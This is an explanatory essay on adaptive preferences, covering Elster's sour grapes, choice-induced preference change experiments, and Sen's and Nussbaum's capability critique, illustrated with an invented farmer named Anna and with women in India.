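# Adaptive preferences and whether satisfying actual wants tracks wellbeing

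## What adaptive preferences are and what it would mean for wants to track wellbeing

An adaptive preference is a want that a person has at least partly because the alternatives were, or seemed, out of reach. Begon explains in *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) that critics first raised the idea in philosophy against theorists who judge how people are doing by their wants and take those wants as given.

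An invented case shows the worry. At sixteen Anna badly wanted to train as a nurse. The nearest college was a day's journey away, her parents could not pay the fees, and they needed her on the farm. At forty she no longer wants to be a nurse. She wants a fair price for her milk and her children close by, and she mostly has both. When a neighbour brings up nursing, she says hospitals are gloomy and she would have hated the work.

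Anna has almost everything she wants. Does that show her life is going well for her, or only that she has come to want little?

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean how well a life goes for the person living it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, the term covers what is ultimately good *for* someone, which is separate from moral worth. Even if Anna was an admirable daughter when she stayed on the farm, staying may not have been good for her.

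### Getting what one wants and feeling content

Calling Anna "satisfied" can mean that the world is as she wants it to be (preference satisfaction) or that she feels content (felt satisfaction). The two often go together, but either can occur without the other.

As Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, philosophers usually count a desire as fulfilled if the desired thing comes about, whether or not the person learns of it or feels anything. In a well-known example from Derek Parfit, you meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, strongly hope they are cured, and never meet them again. The stranger later recovers without your knowing, so your desire is fulfilled but you feel nothing. Conversely, a man who wants a faithful wife and wrongly believes he has one may feel perfectly content even though his desire is unfulfilled.

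Adaptation could change what people want or how they feel about their lives. Someone might stop wanting something and stay miserable, or make peace with a loss while still wanting what they lost. Life-satisfaction surveys measure how people feel about their lives, so a cheerful answer from a poor respondent does not by itself show that they have come to want less.

### What makes a life go well

Philosophers usually sort theories of wellbeing into three kinds, and each gives a different reason for being pleased or worried about Anna.

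Hedonists hold that wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the classic source, measured an experience mainly by how long it lasts and how intense it is. A hedonist would care about Anna's lost career only so far as it changed how her days feel to her. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they like, such as that of writing a great novel, without them actually doing it. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about more than how life feels.

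Desire theorists hold that a life goes well for someone to the extent that their desires are satisfied, with stronger desires counting for more. This handles the experience machine case, since a person who wants to write a novel does not satisfy that desire by hallucinating that she has written one. Another strong reason for the theory is that it is hard to believe you benefit a person by giving her things she does not care about and never will.

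Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people, and that their goodness cannot be reduced to pleasure or satisfied desire. They judge how well a life goes by an objective standard, one that does not depend on what the person wants. They would ask what Anna has learned, whom she loves, and perhaps whether she has had much say in how her life went. Critics call this élitist because it allows that something could be good for Anna even if she neither wants nor enjoys it.

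Heathwood points out that virtually everyone wants the things on the usual objective lists, so desire theorists and list theorists will normally agree that these things benefit people. Adaptive preferences matter to the theory of wellbeing because they remove that agreement. If a person has gone without schooling for so long that she no longer wants any, a list theorist will say she is missing something good, but a desire theorist, at first sight, will not.

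### Three claims about wants and wellbeing

People who say that wants track wellbeing may mean different things, and the history of economics helps explain why. In 1920 the economist A. C. Pigou held that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. He needed something measurable, so he proposed to measure those states indirectly, through people's desires and how much they would pay to satisfy them. According to Heathwood, later welfare economists kept this measure but stopped treating it as a measure of states of consciousness. In 1977 John Harsanyi wrote that in deciding what is good for an individual "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences".

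Pigou was treating desire as a sign of wellbeing. Harsanyi's principle fits better with the *constitutive claim*, that wellbeing consists in having one's wants satisfied. The more modest *evidential claim* is that people's wants are a good indication of their wellbeing, though wellbeing itself may be something else, perhaps pleasure or a list of goods. The *policy claim* is that governments should go by what people want, whatever wellbeing turns out to be. Hersch's *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?* gives one possible ground for the policy claim, that elected governments ought to enact the will of the people. One can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. Anna's case raises a different problem for each.

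The constitutive claim is the most vulnerable to counterexamples because it covers every case. If even one person is badly off despite having their wants satisfied, and no desire theorist can explain that verdict, then wellbeing is not the satisfaction of wants. Heathwood lists adaptation among the objections because a person who trims his wants to his predicament gets everything he wants, yet his situation seems unfortunate. A desire theorist can reject that intuition and deny that Anna is badly off, or can say that her actual wants are the wrong ones to count. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, takes the second approach. He reports that most philosophers and welfare economists see serious problems in counting actual preferences, the ones people happen to have, and he defends a version that counts only preferences formed on accurate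 information and with some care.

One contented farmer does much less damage to the evidential claim, since good evidence can mislead now and then. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, conclude that welfare is not preference satisfaction, because people sometimes choose for the sake of others and sometimes choose on false beliefs. They still think preferences can serve as fallible evidence. In Daniel Hausman's version of this view, as Hersch sets it out, a person's choices are evidence of what is good for her when three conditions hold:

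- she has true beliefs about which alternatives are feasible;
- she is a competent judge of what would be good for her;
- she is choosing with her own wellbeing in view.

Adaptation can undermine any of the three. Anna may have been wrong about the fees, talked herself into underrating nursing, or got so used to putting the farm first that her choices no longer aim at her own good. Even if none of this is true of her, her choices would show only which of the lives open to her is best for her. They would not show how good that life is, or how much better she might have done with a wider option set (the range of things a person can actually do, have or become). Similarly, a prisoner's preference for the upper bunk is good evidence about which bunk is better for him, but not about how good his life is.

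Random errors tend to cancel out over a large population. But if people with few options regularly come to want less, satisfaction of their wants will tend to overstate their wellbeing, and these are the people a welfare measure most should identify. The evidential claim therefore depends on how often this happens, which is an empirical question.

The evidential view faces other objections. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, argues that it does not yet fully solve the problem it is meant to solve. Hersch objects to how Hausman would have policy-makers apply it. Hausman wants them to check his conditions against platitudes, such as that illness makes people worse off, so that they need no theory of wellbeing. Hersch replies that platitudes support life-satisfaction surveys, or figures on calories and life expectancy,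 equally well. When those measures disagree with people's choices, Hausman's account gives officials no way to decide which to follow. We should expect such disagreement wherever people have adapted to deprivation.

The policy claim does not depend on wellbeing, so it can hold even if Anna's wants are a poor guide to her good. But if we follow people's wants out of respect for their will, it matters whether the wants are really theirs and whether some earlier injustice produced them. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, starts from the idea that consent is both very important and suspicious. A man who hands his wallet to an armed robber has agreed to do so, perhaps even enthusiastically, but the robber still does not own the wallet.

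Begon distinguishes the personal question from the political one most sharply, separating preferences that are a bad guide to a person's own interests from preferences that are a bad guide to what the person is justly owed. A mother who goes short of food so that her children can eat may be right about what matters to her, and may be acting rationally, but it would still be wrong for a health service to treat her as needing less than a man who complains more. Begon adds that the two questions become one for welfarists, by whom she means theorists who let people's interests directly settle their entitlements, while all other theorists have to ask both.

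The separation also protects people, because a low opinion of Anna's wants doesn't justify overruling them. The Stanford entry on wellbeing notes that one can consistently hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people and still forbid all paternalistic interference with their lives. Enoch thinks having the final say over one's own affairs is valuable in itself, which is partly why he keeps his political conclusions tentative.

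### Three families of definition

Writers define adaptive preferences differently, partly because they use the term for different purposes. Terlazzo (2015), in *Adaptive preferences*, distinguishes philosophers who are developing a theory of wellbeing from those who need a tool for reducing oppression. The definitions fall into roughly three groups.

Some define an adaptive preference as one a person has at least partly because alternatives were unavailable, as when the fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009), defines the idea broadly to include wants formed under limits as well as wants that changed because of them. This definition covers a standard case from the wellbeing literature, in which an orphan raised from infancy in a monastery is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener. He chooses to stay a monk,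 having no conception of the other two lives. He did not give up a wish to cook, because he was never in a position to form one.

Others treat a preference as adaptive when the person did not form it *autonomously*, that is, in a self-governing way. Colburn's *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences* (2011) blames covert influence. The true explanation of the preference is necessarily hidden from the person, so she has not decided on it for herself. Anna cites the gloom of hospitals, when the real causes were distance and money. Suppose she had faced those causes and deliberately worked to lose the wish. Jon Elster, the social theorist behind much of this debate, called this character planning, and on his view her new preference would not be adaptive.

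Using autonomy to define adaptive preferences is difficult because philosophers disagree about autonomy at least as much as they do about adaptation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who counts her own interests as less important than her husband's and defers to him gladly. On Harry Frankfurt's account, a preference is autonomous if the person wholeheartedly identifies with it, so hers appears to be autonomous. Other theorists hold that a preference for subservience could never be autonomous, whatever its history. Marilyn Friedman allows that a woman might stay with an abusive partner after real critical reflection. Enoch holds that adaptive preferences fall short of autonomy only when injustice helped to cause them, while Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, regards all adaptive preferences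 as nonautonomous. Whether the same woman's preferences count as adaptive therefore depends on the theory of autonomy used.

A last group defines adaptive preferences as those that conflict with *flourishing*, meaning preferences for things that aren't good for people to want. Martha Nussbaum argues that adjusting to reality is often healthy. Most children who dream of being the world's best opera singer later drop the idea, often without noticing, and nobody thinks their adult ambitions are suspect. She thinks a change of preference is a problem only when people end up wanting something they ought not to want. Serene Khader also defines adaptive preferences in terms of flourishing, though in a weaker form.

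These families of definitions give different results in real cases. The Stanford entry on autonomy describes a successful, well-liked student who spends a lot of time and money trying to get "the right look". A definition based on flourishing can easily count her preference as adaptive. It is much less clear that an availability definition can, since no missing option obviously explains what she wants.

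From here on, an adaptive preference is a preference explained at least partly by the real or perceived unavailability of alternatives. The definition includes perceived unavailability because Anna's wish could also have faded if the college had offered a scholarship that nobody told her about. The unavailability must also help explain the preference. If she had spent a month on a ward and disliked it, her change of mind would have come from learning, not from the lack of a college place.

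The main reason for choosing the availability definition is that it identifies adaptive preferences only by their origin, which leaves open whether satisfying them is good for people. If adaptive preferences are defined as preferences for what is bad for people, it follows trivially that satisfying them can leave people badly off, and a desire theorist will fairly object that an objective standard of wellbeing is built into the definition. Autonomy definitions also make adaptive preferences faulty by definition, but in a different way.

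This definition is broad enough to cover the retired opera dreamer as well as Anna and the kidnap victim who no longer wants to leave. Begon remarks that in one sense all our preferences are adaptive, since everyone's wants take some account of what they can expect to get. This breadth would be a defect only if calling a preference adaptive were meant to condemn it, and here it is not. Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing. Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, goes further and argues that if the typical examples are problematic at all, it cannot be because they are adaptive.

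If it ever became cheap to give everyone most of what they now want, unmet wants would no longer be the main sign that a life was going badly. How well people's lives went would depend heavily on where their wants had come from. Anna, for example, could get everything on her list and still never hear about the college.

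## How unavailable options change what people want

Anna's wish to be a nurse faded between sixteen and forty. Jon Elster's essay *Sour grapes* (1982) gives the best-known account of how that can happen. Its title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach a bunch of grapes and decides they are sour.

The process starts when something blocks a want. Anna wants to train as a nurse, but the college is too far away and her parents can't pay. She goes on wanting it for a while, though Elster thinks people find it very hard to live with wants they cannot fulfil. Then her desire weakens, because this eases her discomfort. She doesn't decide on the change or notice it, just as people shift in an uncomfortable chair without noticing.

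Elster suggested that reducing *cognitive dissonance* might be involved here. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, describe dissonance as the discomfort people feel when their preferences and behaviour are inconsistent, as when they choose something they don't like. Anna was frustrated, which is not quite the same, since people can be frustrated without being inconsistent. The difference matters because most of the laboratory evidence concerns inconsistency.

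Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to question utilitarians, meaning here people who judge a policy by how far it satisfies wants. If somebody shuts the fox out of the vineyard, these utilitarians will find no loss, since the fox thinks the grapes are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he was convinced he would never get any. Elster asks why wants should decide who gets what if they were themselves "shaped by a process that preempts the choice."

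The same problem could arise when a council decides whether to fund a bus from Anna's village to the college. It may ask the local women whether they want to train as nurses, find that hardly any do, and decide not to pay for the bus. But some of the women who say no stopped wanting to train because there was no bus.

### Other ways a want can change

Elster reserves the term "adaptive preference" for wants that change in this unnoticed way, and he holds that such wants are not autonomous. The availability definition is broader and also covers wants that a missing option shapes in other ways. How a person's want was shaped still matters, because it affects which remedies work.

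The fox is an awkward example of a changed want. In La Fontaine's French version, which Elster prints at the head of a chapter in *Sour Grapes* (1983), the fox calls the grapes too green. That is a false belief about the grapes. If he had still believed they were ripe but stopped wanting them, he would have made no mistake. Elster illustrates the difference with a man who misses a promotion. The man misreads his situation if he tells himself that his superiors are afraid of his talent, but he changes what he wants if he decides that the top job isn't worth having.

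In *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, Breakey adds that the fox has overgeneralised. It may be sensible for him to stop wanting the grapes, but he concludes that nobody would want them. Anna does something similar when she says hospitals are gloomy. A week on a ward might correct that belief, though she might still not want to be a nurse.

Learning can also change what people want, and from outside it may look just like adaptation. Elster discusses a farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city but prefers city life once he has lived there. He may have learned what the city had to offer, or he may have got used to the only life he now had. Elster's test is to send him back to the country. If he soon prefers the country again, he had merely adapted each time, but if he goes on missing the city, his preference for it probably came from learning.

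Elster admits that the test isn't conclusive, since addictions can also be hard to reverse and further experience can undo what someone has learned. Mongin (1991), in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, asks whether a farmer who has worked in the city and returns, full of nostalgia, to the country is well informed or just an addict. The test would be even less clear if Anna were offered a college place at forty, because she now has children and a farm to leave behind, which she didn't when she wanted a place at sixteen.

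Habits can form without frustration. A woman who has milked cows at five every morning for twenty years may like the routine because it is hers, even if she could always have done something else. Habits can also outlast the conditions that produced them. If Anna turned down a free place because she couldn't imagine a different kind of morning, Elster's account of relief would explain little of her refusal.

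In other cases, someone else changes what a person wants. If Anna's father had spent years disparaging nurses to keep her on the farm, we would call that manipulation. Elster insists that sour grapes is instead a process within the person. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but that benefit does not explain the contentment. The subjects adapt because they find it painful to want what they cannot have. Manipulation and sour grapes can also work together. A father who hides a scholarship letter makes an option seem unavailable, and his daughter may then stop wanting it without further pressure from him.

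Breakey also distinguishes changed wants from *resignation*, in which a person still wants something but stops acting on that want. People who learn that nothing they do improves their situation may become passive, and others come to think that their own happiness doesn't count. Both groups still have their wants, so an observer who goes only by what people ask for or strive for will wrongly conclude that they are satisfied.

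Adaptation is hardest to distinguish from character planning. If Anna had deliberately tried to learn to love the farm, Elster would say that she acted on a desire about her own desires, whereas sour grapes result from something more like a drive.

In *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, Colburn looks for a principled version of this distinction and has trouble finding one in Elster. Elster sometimes calls adaptation "purely causal", but planning has causes too. He sometimes stresses that adaptation is unconscious, but people normally come to want food and sleep without consciously trying to, and nobody thinks those wants are suspect. The contrast between drives and desires about desires seems more promising, but it doesn't match the contrast between unconscious and conscious change. Colburn describes a wife whose desire to have only obedient desires unconsciously suppresses her wish not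 to wash the dishes, and someone whose hunger leads her to deliberately cultivate a taste for cheap food.

Most real cases probably fall in between. Breakey's examples include people who burn their old photographs or tell themselves to grow up. They know roughly what they are doing, but they are far from following a programme of self-training.

### Downgrading and overshooting

Elster also thought that adaptation usually lowers people's opinion of what they can't have, while character planning aims to raise their opinion of what they can. For example, a man in an imperfect marriage can dwell on the faults of the women who turned him down, or he can cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him.

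It is hard to tell from someone's preferences whether they have come to value one option less or the other more. Say that at sixteen Anna would have given nursing 8 out of 10 and farming 5. She would come to prefer farming if nursing fell to 3 or if farming rose to 10. An economist who records only how she ranks the two would see the same reversal either way. Mongin traces the problem to ordinary utility theory, which has no absolute zero point from which to measure a rise or fall.

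Elster also claims that adaptation tends to overshoot. People who deliberately change their wants can stop when those wants match their options, but people who adapt without noticing often end up wanting less than they could get. Anna might have come to scorn hospitals so much that she also ignores a part-time job at the village clinic, which she could easily get.

Breakey thinks this happens because, in many of Elster's examples, people work up a dislike of what they can't have and get into the habit of thinking only about its faults. The dislike can easily become stronger than their peace of mind requires. Underneath, they still want the thing, which is why their attitude changes so quickly when it becomes available. If that is what happened to Anna, she never lost her desire to be a nurse, and even a theorist who counts only actual desires could say that she has an unsatisfied desire.

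These observations are plausible, but Elster did not test them. Mongin makes this complaint about overshooting and adds that the two processes often mix. A soldier might ask for a posting to the front to make himself braver and then grow callous there. His callousness would be weak evidence for or against Elster's claim, because he planned only part of the change.

### Wanting something because it is out of reach

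People sometimes want a thing more because they can't have it, the reverse of the fox who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. Elster calls these preferences *counteradaptive*, as when the grass looks greener on the other side of the fence. He thinks they are good evidence that drives can shape wants, because nobody would choose to have such preferences.

One of his examples is a man who longs for Paris when he is in London and for London when he is in Paris. Mongin objects that this man can travel to either city whenever he likes, so his wants change with his location while his options stay the same. The neighbour's grass is a better counterpart to the grapes because a fence keeps people off it.

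Traditional economic models of scarcity also hold that people value a resource more once it becomes scarce, as the psychologist Hallgeir Sjåstad explains in Folkestad's *Why do we give up so easily?*. There are proverbs about wanting unavailable things more and about wanting them less, so we can't infer just from an option being missing whether people will want it less. That may well depend on the person, or on whether the option still seems nearly within reach.

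### The case for fitting wants to the possible

La Fontaine ends his fable of the fox and the grapes by asking whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. The Stoics and Epicureans, the two main Hellenistic schools of ethics, would have had some sympathy with the fox. They thought happiness depends heavily on having wants one can fulfil, so it is unwise to keep wants that are unlikely to be fulfilled or that require too much sacrifice to pursue.

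Breakey defends a version of this that he calls Hellenistic adaptation, in which someone loses a desire because, in her situation, having it was not making her happy. Anna wouldn't qualify if she chose farming and still longed for the hospital. But Breakey does not require Stoic training, and he counts changes that are largely unconscious, so some of what Elster calls sour grapes would qualify.

His main argument is that people feel better without hopeless desires. They avoid the disappointment of failing and the fear and stress of depending on luck or other people's decisions. Some wants are uncomfortable in themselves, like an itch, and the discomfort continues if they can't be fulfilled. Hopeless pursuits also use up time and effort that could have gone into something attainable. Epictetus, the Stoic teacher, added that anyone who can give or withhold what you want is in effect your master,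 so you become freer by wanting only what is up to you.

Breakey thinks that people who believe in an objectively good life can accept much of this. Many children wish they could fly, and giving up the wish doesn't deprive them of anything on a plausible list of human goods. He also suggests, though only as a hint, that the *limits* of adaptation might help us find out what people need. If people who lack all control over their lives become resigned and unhappy, and never manage to stop wanting control, then perhaps control is a need.

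One worry is that this makes for unambitious lives. The Stoics replied that people can still take on difficult projects, so long as their satisfaction comes from acting well and doesn't depend entirely on success. That reply is more help to an athlete who trains hard and comes fourth than to Anna, who never got as far as trying.

Breakey's defence has two main limits. First, adaptation goes wrong if people misjudge their options. Epictetus described young women who, flattered by men from the age of fourteen, put all their hopes into adorning themselves. Breakey reads them as unaware of other ways to be happy, and he would presumably say the same about Anna if nobody had told her about an available scholarship. Second, even if it was perfectly sensible for Anna to stop wanting to go to college, that is no reason to close the college to her daughters. Breakey concludes that adapted preferences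 should count when we ask what a person consents to, but should not settle how a society distributes opportunities.

The argument from happiness also takes the person's options as given. It shows that Anna is better off content on the farm than pining there, but not whether she is better off than she would have been as a nurse.

### Experiments on choice

Psychologists have studied a related process since 1956, when Jack Brehm introduced the free-choice experiment. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* describes the design, in which participants rate items such as paintings or holiday destinations, choose between pairs of them, and then rate them all again.

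The important pairs are those whose items got about the same rating the first time. Suppose a participant gives two posters 7 out of 10 each and picks the blue one over the red. Afterwards she gives the blue poster 8 and the red one 6. The "spread" is the change in the chosen item minus the change in the rejected one:

(8 − 7) − (6 − 7) = 2

For half a century, researchers found positive spreads and usually took them as evidence of dissonance reduction, in which people come to like an option less because turning down something they like is uncomfortable.

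In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen showed that the spread could appear even if nobody's preferences had changed. Ratings are rough, so our participant may have liked the blue poster slightly more from the start even though she rated both posters 7. If so, she was more likely to choose it and to rate it higher the next time. Because her choice reveals her existing taste, sorting the posters into "chosen" and "rejected" partly sorts them by how much she already liked them.

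Izuma and Murayama illustrated the problem with a simulation. They gave ten imaginary participants fixed preferences over 80 items, added random noise to the ratings and choices, and ran the experiment 10,000 times. Between the first and second ratings, the chosen items rose relative to the rejected ones, even though no true preference had changed.

Chen and Risen also proposed a remedy, a control condition in which people rate the items twice and choose only afterwards. The choice cannot affect ratings made before it, so any spread in this condition, and they did find some, must come from the artefact. In their first study, the ordinary order of tasks produced no reliable extra spread. When they made the choice more important to participants, the extra spread was borderline (p = 0.06).

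Tali Sharot and colleagues designed an experiment in which people's choices could not reveal their tastes. They told participants that they were choosing between holiday destinations that would flash up for two thousandths of a second, but the screen showed strings of nonsense letters. Participants later gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked. Their ratings did not rise in this way when a computer did the picking.

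Johansson and colleagues (2013) used a trick known as choice blindness, in which people choose one of two faces and the experimenter secretly gives them the other as if they had chosen it. When participants saw the same pairs again, they picked the originally rejected faces more often and rated them as more attractive. Their existing tastes should have led them to favour the faces they first chose, so Chen and Risen's objection is weak here.

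Studies that remove the artefact find a smaller effect than traditional studies do. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 traditional studies had found a Cohen's *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) of 0.61. Izuma and Murayama pooled four corrected studies and got 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) combined 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.49 and no evidence that publication bias explained it. If two groups with bell-shaped scores differ by 0.40, the average member of the higher group scores above about 66% of the lower one.

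So choosing does seem to change preferences by a modest amount. It is less clear whether discomfort is the cause. Lee and Holyoak (2024) describe dissonance reduction as the common interpretation of the spread, but there are others. The psychologist Daryl Bem's theory of self-perception holds that people work out what they like partly by watching what they do. Someone can think "I picked it, so I must like it" without feeling any discomfort.

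### Experiments on obstacles and failure

Neither Anna nor the fox turned down anything they could have had, so studies in which circumstances make an option unavailable match Elster's story more closely.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, studied political and social outcomes that their participants were not responsible for, so the participants had no choice of their own to justify. They predicted that people would start to rationalise such outcomes before they happened. In two studies, participants did adjust how desirable they judged a future event to be.

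Sjåstad, Roy Baumeister and Michael Ent tested the fable more directly. In Scientific American's *Does Failure Make Victory Seem Sweeter?*, Sjåstad's team describes experiments in Norway and the United States that tested whether failure makes a goal look better, like the greener grass, or worse, like the grapes. Pedersen (2020), in *Greener grass or sour grapes?*, gives the total as 1,304 people over six experiments. In five of them, the researchers randomly gave people good or poor feedback on a practice round of a cognitive test, and in the other the feedback was about academic performance. Participants then predicted how they would feel about doing well in future. Those who had received poor feedback placed less value on future success, as the fable suggests.

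The random feedback is a strength because people who fail in ordinary life may have cared less to begin with, while chance decided who "failed" here. But the researchers asked for predictions about feelings, and a person can underestimate how much she would enjoy success while wanting it as much as ever. In that case, the result would be a change of belief, closer to the fox's mistake about the grapes than to the loss of a want. Also, a poor practice score only makes success look less likely, without removing the option.

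### From ratings to whole lives

The experiments with posters and practice tests involve much lower stakes than Anna's twenty-four years on the farm. The free-choice experiments also mostly concern near ties, where a small push is enough to put one item ahead. To explain Anna's case, adaptation would have to overturn a strong preference about how to spend her life.

Perhaps it could, since the pressure on her was far greater than an ethics committee would allow in an experiment, and it came back every time she thought about nursing. Many small shifts in the same direction might add up to a large one, but they might also fade, or each might make the next smaller by leaving less discomfort to relieve. An effect of 0.40 after a single choice is consistent with all of these possibilities.

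There is little evidence on how long the changes last. Sharot and colleagues re-tested people after three years, but Izuma and Murayama doubt that the results show a lasting change. The same participants made the choices for both conditions, some on the first day and the comparison choices three years later, after rating everything again, so the noise in the two sets may have differed. Sharot and colleagues also did not report a significant difference between the conditions at the later date.

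The averages also hide differences between people. A modest average could result from everybody adapting a little, or from some people adapting a lot while others wanted the forbidden thing more. The difference matters for measuring welfare because, in the second case, the satisfaction of wants would badly overstate how well some people are doing, and nobody could tell from the average who they were.

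The experiments are evidence that the process Elster described is real. People's evaluations can shift after a choice or a setback, often in ways that make their situation easier to accept. To find out how often this happens to people with few options, and how far it goes, researchers have to study those people. They can survey the poor or, better, offer some of them the missing option and see whether they want it.

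## The capability critique of satisfied wants

The economist Amartya Sen thinks adaptation is a reason to stop judging poor people's wellbeing by their wants or their happiness. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) imagines a man who is poor, exploited, overworked and ill, but whom religion, propaganda or cultural pressure has made content. Sen can't believe that this man is doing well just because he is satisfied. Sen thinks happiness is worth having, but that it isn't the only thing that counts.

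His argument runs roughly like this:

1. What people want, and what it pains them to go without, depends partly on what they think they can get.
2. People who have lived with deprivation for a long time think they can get very little, so they tend to want little and to be content with it.
3. A measure based on satisfied desires or on happiness will therefore make them look better off than they are.
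4. So we need a different measure, one that records their hunger or illness whether or not they mind it.

Sen wrote that feasibility affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get", as the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns quotes him in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Suppose a woman has four of the ten things she wants, and over the years she stops wanting five of the six she lacks. She now has four of the five things she wants, so her share of satisfied wants has risen from 40% to 80%, though nothing in her life has improved.

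Sen's evidence for the second step came partly from Indian health surveys that are hard to interpret. The step about looking "better off than they are" holds only if hunger is bad even for someone who doesn't mind it, which a strict desire theorist will deny.

Sen's second argument, which such a theorist may find harder to dismiss, is that desiring something is different from valuing it. A man can say without contradiction that he still values something he doesn't have but has learned to be happy without it. Anna might think nursing is a better job than farming but no longer want to be a nurse. If so, a measure of her desires misses something that matters by her own standards, and we don't need an objective standard to see that. The argument is limited, though, because a person's values can adapt too.

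Sen instead looks at people's *capabilities*, their real opportunities to do or be things of value, such as being well nourished or able to read. He calls the things they actually do or are *functionings*. A fasting monk and a labourer with no food may be equally hungry, but the monk could eat, so only the labourer lacks the capability to be well nourished. Sen doesn't think counting income or goods is enough either, because people need different amounts to live equally well. A woman with intestinal parasites needs more food than her healthy neighbour to be as well nourished.

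A capability measure assesses Anna at sixteen by whether she could train as a nurse. She could not, and her opinion of hospitals at forty does not change that.

### Nussbaum's list and the women behind it

Sen has never drawn up an official list of capabilities, but the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has, and she wants governments to guarantee everything on it to every citizen. Its ten headings are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason, which includes planning one's own life; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment, which covers political participation and property.

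Many women have not wanted some of these things for themselves. Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* examines this problem through the lives of women in India. One of them, Jayamma, worked at a brick kiln that paid women less than men for heavier work and gave them no chance of promotion. She didn't complain, because she thought this was how things were and would stay. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children, and she also did all the housework. According to Nussbaum, this didn't seem wrong to her either, and she "didn't waste time yearning for another way".

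Another woman, Vasanti, stayed for years with a husband who beat her. She thought the beatings were painful and bad, but she also thought that women who depend on men have to put up with such things. She eventually left, and now spends much of her time helping other battered women report their cases and goading the police into acting on them.

Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme arrived, they apparently felt no anger about this. They didn't think of themselves as malnourished or of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they protested to the local government and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They also washed more often and kept flies off their food, and when Nussbaum asked what had changed most,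 they answered almost in chorus that they were cleaner now.

Vasanti already knew that her situation was bad, but she did not know that she had a right to anything better. Jayamma and the women in Andhra Pradesh first had to see that something was wrong.

### Between trusting every want and ignoring them all

Nussbaum uses the cases to attack two opposite views. The first is *subjective welfarism*, the view that all existing preferences count equally in politics and that social choices should add them up somehow. She grants that people hold it out of respect for others and a reluctance to impose things on them. But it gives officials no grounds to object to an unjust arrangement once its victims have accepted it. They would have no reason to correct Jayamma's unequal pay if she puts up with it, or to provide clean water to a village where nobody asks for it.

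She adds a point from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that laws and institutions help create people's preferences. If women take no interest in owning land because the law has never let them own any, a government can't reasonably cite their lack of interest to defend the law.

Some critics reply that colonisers used to say the same thing, that the locals don't know their own good. Nussbaum answers by citing Jawaharlal Nehru, who wrote from a British prison that Indians had developed the mentality of "a good country-house servant", whose greatest ambition was a promotion within the house. Nehru was describing his own people, and he was arguing for independence. So people can recognise adaptation in their own group, but that doesn't make it safe for outsiders to accuse them of it.

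The opposite view, which Nussbaum calls *platonism*, is that people's wants have no bearing on what is good, because power and habit distort them so easily. She objects that platonists disregard what people have learned from living. She thinks it matters that the women in Andhra Pradesh are pleased with the changes and would not go back.

Nussbaum holds that the list rests mainly on an argument about what a life worthy of human dignity requires, with wants as supporting evidence. Wants have changed the list at least once. She had given property rights little room, partly because in American law schools she mostly heard about them from people attacking redistribution. Then women in India told her how much it meant to them to own land in their own names, and she decided her thinking had been muddled.

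Nussbaum most trusts wants that change in only one direction. Women who learn to read don't wish they had stayed illiterate, and women who have stood up to violence don't want to return to it. This is close to Elster's test for the farm labourer. Some women do go back to the veil or to a traditional life at home, but Nussbaum replies that they are giving up one way of using their freedom while keeping the freedom itself. She describes Hamida Khala, a Pakistani woman who regretted giving up the veil but still fiercely opposed a campaign to make it compulsory.

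Nussbaum acknowledges that one item, a relationship with animals and nature, does badly on this test. People who get used to living with nature can apparently adjust to living without it. Scandinavian colleagues insisted on adding the item, while some South Asian participants disliked animals and thought it a romantic flourish.

The one-way pattern is decent evidence, but it comes largely from women in self-help groups and government programmes. Women who found these groups and programmes useless had less reason to stay and talk to Nussbaum, who says that her stories give the subject an optimistic slant.

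### Baber's reply

Baber (2017) argues in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* that most of these women's preferences never adapted. She accuses Nussbaum of treating desires as felt cravings, which cause frustration when they go unmet. For Baber, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, and people can have it without craving anything. She gives her own diet as an example. She no longer yearns for bread and cheese, and in the supermarket she heads for the vegetables out of habit, but she would still choose the cheese if it didn't make her fat.

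She ranks Jayamma's options in the same way, from best to worst:

- a better job and no frustration;
- the present job and no frustration;
- the present job with frustration and outrage.

The better job isn't available, so Jayamma does as well as she can by keeping her present one and not getting upset about it. This is ordinary good sense, and Baber sees no deformed preference in it. On this reading, someone who equates wellbeing with satisfied preferences can still explain why Jayamma is badly off, because she would prefer the better job and can't get it. They can also recommend giving her that job, since calming her down wouldn't satisfy her preference for it.

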